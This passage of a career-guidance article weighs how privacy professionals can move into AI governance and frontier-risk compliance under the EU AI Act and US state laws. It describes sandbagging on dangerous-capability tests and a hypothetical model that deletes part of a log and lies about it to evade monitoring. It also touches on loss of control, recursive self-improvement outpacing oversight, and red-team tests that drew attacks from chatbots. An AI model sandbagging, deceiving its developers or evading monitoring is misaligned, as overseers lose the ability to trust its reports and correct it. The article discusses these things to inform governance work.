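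Axipro and Vanta, which published the article, both sell compliance services, so both gain if companies believe they are understaffed. The study also covers only 30-day periods in 2026, with no matching count from an earlier year, so it cannot show whether hiring rose as the Act's deadlines approached or fell when the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

Evidence from outside the EU also suggests that the Act is only one cause. Wiese and colleagues studied employers' demand for AI ethics and governance skills in adverts from before the Act became law. Half of the US privacy adverts from 2025 mentioned AI, though the US has no comparable federal law. European rules can still influence American employers, and those adverts mentioned the GDPR 594 times, more than any US privacy law. But the simplest explanation for most of the AI references is that the companies were using AI or wanted to appear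 to be.

Tight budgets may limit the number of new posts. In January 2026, ISACA, an association for people in IT audit, security and risk, published a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals. Of these, 43% said their privacy budget was underfunded, and half expected it to fall over the next 12 months. A privacy office short of money is more likely to add AI to an existing employee's duties than to recruit. That favours people who already work in privacy. They may get AI experience without applying for a new job, but they may not get a raise.

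People who want to change employer should probably look first at large organisations, because companies with more than 5,000 employees posted half of the governance jobs in Axipro's study.

### Which jobs suit which privacy background

The eight types of work in the IAPP's AI Governance Skills Framework describe the jobs better than job titles do. Casovan and her colleagues based them on public job profiles from several regions and industries, collected between January and July 2026, and on IAPP surveys going back to 2023. They found that many profiles overlap. The IAPP will use the framework to plan its training, so it has a commercial interest in how the framework divides the field.

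The shortest move is from privacy law into AI legal work. In the credit-scoring case, that means negotiating access to the vendor's test results, or deciding whether the bank has become the provider by changing the model. Policy work, such as writing the bank's rules on which AI tools staff may use, is also a short move. A privacy lawyer will have more to learn about how models fail than about how to read the Act.

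Assurance is the most natural choice for a DPO, because it involves checking other people's systems and reporting what is wrong, and it preserves the independence that the GDPR requires. The weak point is statistics, since an auditor of a scoring model has to judge whether its error rates are acceptable, not just confirm that they are documented. Governance and risk jobs also draw on a DPO's experience of running assessments, but they often include approving systems or setting limits, which a serving DPO should not do.

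Privacy engineers, who build privacy controls into software, are best placed for technical and product work, such as logging a model's decisions or setting up alerts for data drift. These jobs may also pay best. In the technology sector, Kanthasamy and Jones report a median of $221,000 for technical AI governance roles and $205,000 for legal and compliance roles. Few privacy professionals can make this move quickly, since it requires programming and experience of testing models. The programming language Python appeared in only 96 of the 1,143 privacy adverts.

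Ethics work has no obvious counterpart in a privacy office. Some of it, such as asking affected groups what they think of a system, resembles the consultation in a good impact assessment, but employers may prefer people with a research background.

The AIGP is most useful when it covers something missing from a CV. A privacy engineer can use it to show some knowledge of the law, and a lawyer can use it to show a basic grasp of how organisations develop and test AI. A DPO who has already reviewed several AI systems gains less from it.

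### Other certificates

Some of these jobs call for a more specialised qualification. Leland's *AI Governance Certification* (2026), a comparison on a commercial careers site, describes the AIGP as broad, ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) as meant for experienced IT auditors, and ISO/IEC 42001 courses as preparation for implementers and auditors.

Anyone can take the AIGP, but ISACA requires an established audit qualification, such as its own CISA, for the AAIA, and the CISM or CISSP for Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM). A privacy lawyer with none of these would have to earn one first, which usually takes years of relevant work. People who do qualify benefit from the requirement, because employers can treat the certificate as evidence of experience as well as of a passed exam.

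ISACA also offers Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) and is preparing an AI governance certificate that will compete more closely with the AIGP. In *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, Maundrill (2026) reports that the new certificate was accepting applications for its trial phase in October 2026, with a launch planned for early 2027. ISACA's chief global strategy officer, Chris Dimitriadis, described it as an "umbrella" over professions from cybersecurity to audit and risk. It may appeal most to employers whose IT or security department runs the AI programme, since ISACA's certificates are already familiar there. A privacy professional has little reason to wait for it unless they want to work in one of those departments.

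ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside body can audit an organisation against it, as with ISO 27001 for information security. Individuals can train to implement the standard or to audit organisations against it. Providers such as PECB let people without experience take the exam, but reserve the senior titles for those with enough documented relevant work. The training suits consultants, internal auditors and staff whose customers ask for proof of certification. It is narrower than the AIGP, and meeting the standard does not in itself show that an organisation complies with the AI Act.

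A DPO moving into assurance might therefore get more from an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor course than from the AIGP, particularly if the course leads to supervised audits. The AIGP makes more sense for someone who wants to stay in a privacy team and take on its AI work, though the US adverts suggest getting a CIPP first if they don't already have one.

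## How far the route leads into frontier-risk policy

Employers use "AI governance" for two kinds of work. In a bank or a retailer it usually means organisational AI governance, such as reviewing a credit-scoring system. In a government department, safety institute, think tank or AI laboratory it often means frontier-risk policy, which deals with severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a model that its developers can no longer control. Frontier-risk policy used to have little to do with compliance. Since 2025, several legislatures have turned parts of it into law, and some of the resulting tasks resemble privacy work.

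The AIGP prepares candidates almost entirely for the first kind. One performance indicator in the IAPP's blueprint covers general-purpose models, which probably account for one or two of the six to eight questions on AI-specific law. The blueprint also gives "misalignment with objectives" as an example of a risk, and refers in general terms to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and threat modelling (working out who might misuse it and how). A candidate can pass without knowing how anyone tests a model for dangerous abilities. This balance is reasonable for the people the IAPP designed the exam for, who run AI programmes in ordinary organisations.

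### A developer releases a frontier model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

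The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and much of the same text. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law's first duties also begin on 1 January 2027, but developers have another year before they need a framework and an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

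If the developer offers the model in the EU, the AI Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models applies too. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks.

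| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly | Published, from 2028 | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| At release | Public report summarising risk assessments | Same | Similar, in the Senate's version of the bill | Detailed model report to the AI Office |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
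| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside review | Framework must cover the use of third parties | Same | Annual independent audit, from 2028 | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions |

**Writing the framework.** California and New York list ten subjects that the framework must cover. A privacy manager could draft several of the sections with little help, including those on how the company responds to incidents, when it updates the framework and who is responsible for carrying it out. After a material change, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York also requires a disclosure statement with named contacts, renewed every two years, which is routine for anyone used to dealing with a regulator.

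Choosing the capability thresholds takes different knowledge. A developer might decide to add safeguards once a model can help someone with basic biology training make a known pathogen. Somebody then has to decide how much help is too much and which test would detect it. The state laws leave those choices to the developer. The EU code is stricter. It requires measurable thresholds, at least one of which must be beyond what the model can do now, and the developer must estimate when a future model will cross the next one.

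New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation. That creates a clear role for compliance staff, who know how to check whether a company does what it has promised. It also creates a bad incentive, because a framework with few commitments is easier to follow. A lawyer who removes every firm commitment may protect the company from fines but leave the public less safe.

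The EU code's model report resembles a DPIA in form. It describes the model and its risks, explains why the developer considers them acceptable, and records the safeguards. It must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, a useful requirement that many DPIAs omit. A DPO could check that the report is complete, including the required five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

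Judging whether the tests were any good is much harder. A low score on a weapons test may mean the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The code therefore calls for developers to test the model with at least the skill of the people likely to misuse it, and to give testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

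The code also suggests qualifications for the testers: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, a published or widely used evaluation method of their own, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. The list does not include certificates. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Privacy work gives little preparation for the first three. Privacy engineers' skills apply more directly to monitoring after release, where the code mentions privacy-preserving logging of the model's inputs and outputs.

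To help meet the code's rules on responsibility, a developer can give a senior executive the job of supporting and monitoring risk management, provided that executive does not also run research or product development. This will look familiar to a DPO, because the GDPR's conflict-of-interest rule for DPOs follows similar reasoning. The executive will still need people who can tell when the research team's account of a model is wrong.

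Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden. Under the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties regarding its framework and public reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety.

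That wording allows mixed teams. Someone who has audited privacy programmes could check whether the right executive approved a release and whether the company kept the evidence. The EU code's external evaluators test the model itself, so they need expertise in the particular risk and experience of running evaluations. An Illinois-style audit compares a company's conduct with its own rules, so a company could pass even if its framework sets thresholds too high.

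### Two 72-hour deadlines

New York's incident deadline is the closest match to a duty DPOs already perform. Article 33 of the GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours from when it becomes aware of a personal data breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The New York State Senate's text also sets a 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer determines that a "critical safety incident" has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both deadlines require staff who know whom to contact, even at weekends, and both laws let an organisation add information later.

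The reportable events have little in common. Emailing a customer list to the wrong address can be a reportable breach under the GDPR. New York's law covers four kinds of incident, three of which require harm to have already happened. Those three are death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

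A DPO who assumed that the same number of hours meant the same duty would misjudge the theft of a frontier model's weights. If nobody gets hurt, the theft does not by itself count as a critical safety incident in New York, but the EU code treats it as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days.

The fourth kind of incident does not require an injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Suppose a model deletes part of a log and then gives a false account of what it did. Someone must decide whether this was deception or an ordinary error, and whether it makes a catastrophe more likely. A DPO can run the reporting procedure and make sure the company records its reasons, but the decision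 depends on people who can examine the model's behaviour.

The reports also serve different purposes. A GDPR notice describes the people and records affected, the likely consequences and the organisation's response. If the risk to those people is high, the organisation must usually tell them too. A New York report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the company's internal use of the model. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2028 the state will publish only anonymised totals, so people injured in an incident may not hear from the company under this law.

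### Who gets the jobs

Few companies are subject to these rules. The chairs who led drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet its obligations. The GDPR, by contrast, applied to almost every organisation in Europe. Even if each frontier developer hired dozens of compliance staff, there would be far fewer of these jobs than DPO jobs.

Regulators are hiring too. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts in its AI Office during 2027, to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. The posts are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, who will mainly join the unit for regulation and compliance or the unit for AI safety. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026) notice, which closed on 17 August, placed that job in the compliance unit. For a privacy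 lawyer in Europe, this is probably the most natural way into work on frontier models, because they already know some of the methods used in the law they would enforce.

The safety unit has recruited differently. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, names three early recruits: one from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, one from Google and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the code's chairs, the UK institute used head-hunters and unusually high pay for government to attract technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs wanted the EU's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety, so even if every new contract post went to safety, the total would reach only 80.

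Think tanks mostly want researchers. The *Opportunities Board*, a job board for the effective altruism movement, listed a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for independent research on AI governance, with a deadline of 16 August 2026. The fellowship offered £84,000–£103,500 in London or $134,500–$170,000 in Washington. In its *Research Scholar 2026* advert, the Institute for Law & AI seeks candidates with a legal background, which may come from a law firm, academia or government. A privacy lawyer could meet that requirement, but would also need to show they can do research on advanced AI that decision-makers can use.

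These four notices are far too few to show how often frontier employers ask for the AIGP. Career guidance gives a better idea of what they value, though it reflects the advisers' own priorities. *AI policy in the US government* is a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that steers people towards work on AI risk. For people who need to establish their expertise, it recommends jobs at AI companies, technical degrees, relevant research, courses and fellowships, but doesn't mention the AIGP. It also describes law degrees, previous government work and contacts as valuable, and notes that most federal jobs require US citizenship, which rules out many European DPOs. State government jobs are less competitive, according to the guide, so they may be easier to get. New York will need people for the new office in its Department of Financial Services that administers RAISE.

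80,000 Hours most prominently recommends BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course, which is selective and takes six days full time, or longer part time. Its former students have gone to RAND, GovAI and the policy teams of frontier developers, but a selective course picks people who were already likely to get such jobs. A privacy manager who cannot leave work might prefer Arcadia Impact's *AI Governance Taskforce Program (Winter 2026)*, which is meant for experienced professionals changing careers. Participants work unpaid for eight hours a week over 12 weeks and produce policy research.

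Technical skill remains the scarcest qualification. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* reports that jobs requiring someone who can read a machine-learning paper or assess a report on a model evaluation far outnumber the people qualified for them. It also says that some jobs mainly involve explaining technical ideas to decision-makers. DPOs have done this with engineers and boards for years, but they would need to learn a good deal about models to do it in these jobs.

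### Whether compliance skills reduce severe risks

The case for bringing in privacy people is stronger than it was before these laws existed. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage AI risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. Cooley is a law firm and benefits when companies worry about this, but the Illinois audit requirement supports its description. 80,000 Hours, which has no compliance services to sell, argues that implementation is often a bigger obstacle than a shortage of good ideas. Someone has to turn "report within 72 hours" into a rota, a form and a rule about who decides, and few AI researchers have done that under a regulator's supervision.

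One argument against is that the paperwork can miss risks. 80,000 Hours warns that people in government can do harm by making it look as if someone is managing the risks when nobody is. It compares AI with the American opioid crisis, in which Congress passed laws in 2016 and 2018 aimed mainly at prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl drove deaths up until 2022. A well-kept safety framework could fail in the same way if the dangers it describes are out of date. The AIGP adds to the problem if an employer takes it as evidence of expertise in severe risks, which the exam barely tests.

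The privacy profession has begun to follow this argument. In *A view from DC*, an IAPP column of 4 December 2026, Zweifel-Keegan argues that the first frontier laws treat a model as a finished product that someone can inspect at fixed points. He is the IAPP's managing director in Washington and holds two of its privacy certificates. His subject is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, possibly faster than people can oversee. If that happens, the dangerous period may come while a company is using a model internally, before any release report is due. California and New York already require large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months, but that is slow if the models change every few weeks.

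The column also cites covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office in spring 2026, in which prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok produced "verified, feasible attacks". SB 53 was already in force, and according to its preamble the major developers had published safety frameworks even before it required them. The tests are the strongest evidence for the sceptics because they show that publishing a framework does not guarantee that the safeguards work, though they do not show that the attacks would have met the law's definition of a catastrophe.

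Some of the newer proposals would still create more compliance work. Zweifel-Keegan describes a House bill, the RSI Safety Act, that would require developers to report quarterly on how far they have automated their research and how much human oversight remains. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a stake in the rules, has proposed risk assessments during training, evaluators embedded in companies and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new frontier model to improve its successors. A former DPO could collect the figures for the quarterly report and refuse to sign it if any were missing. But the DPO would need help from someone who can follow the research to check whether the researchers still understand the changes they approve, just as the bank needed a statistician to check its scoring model.
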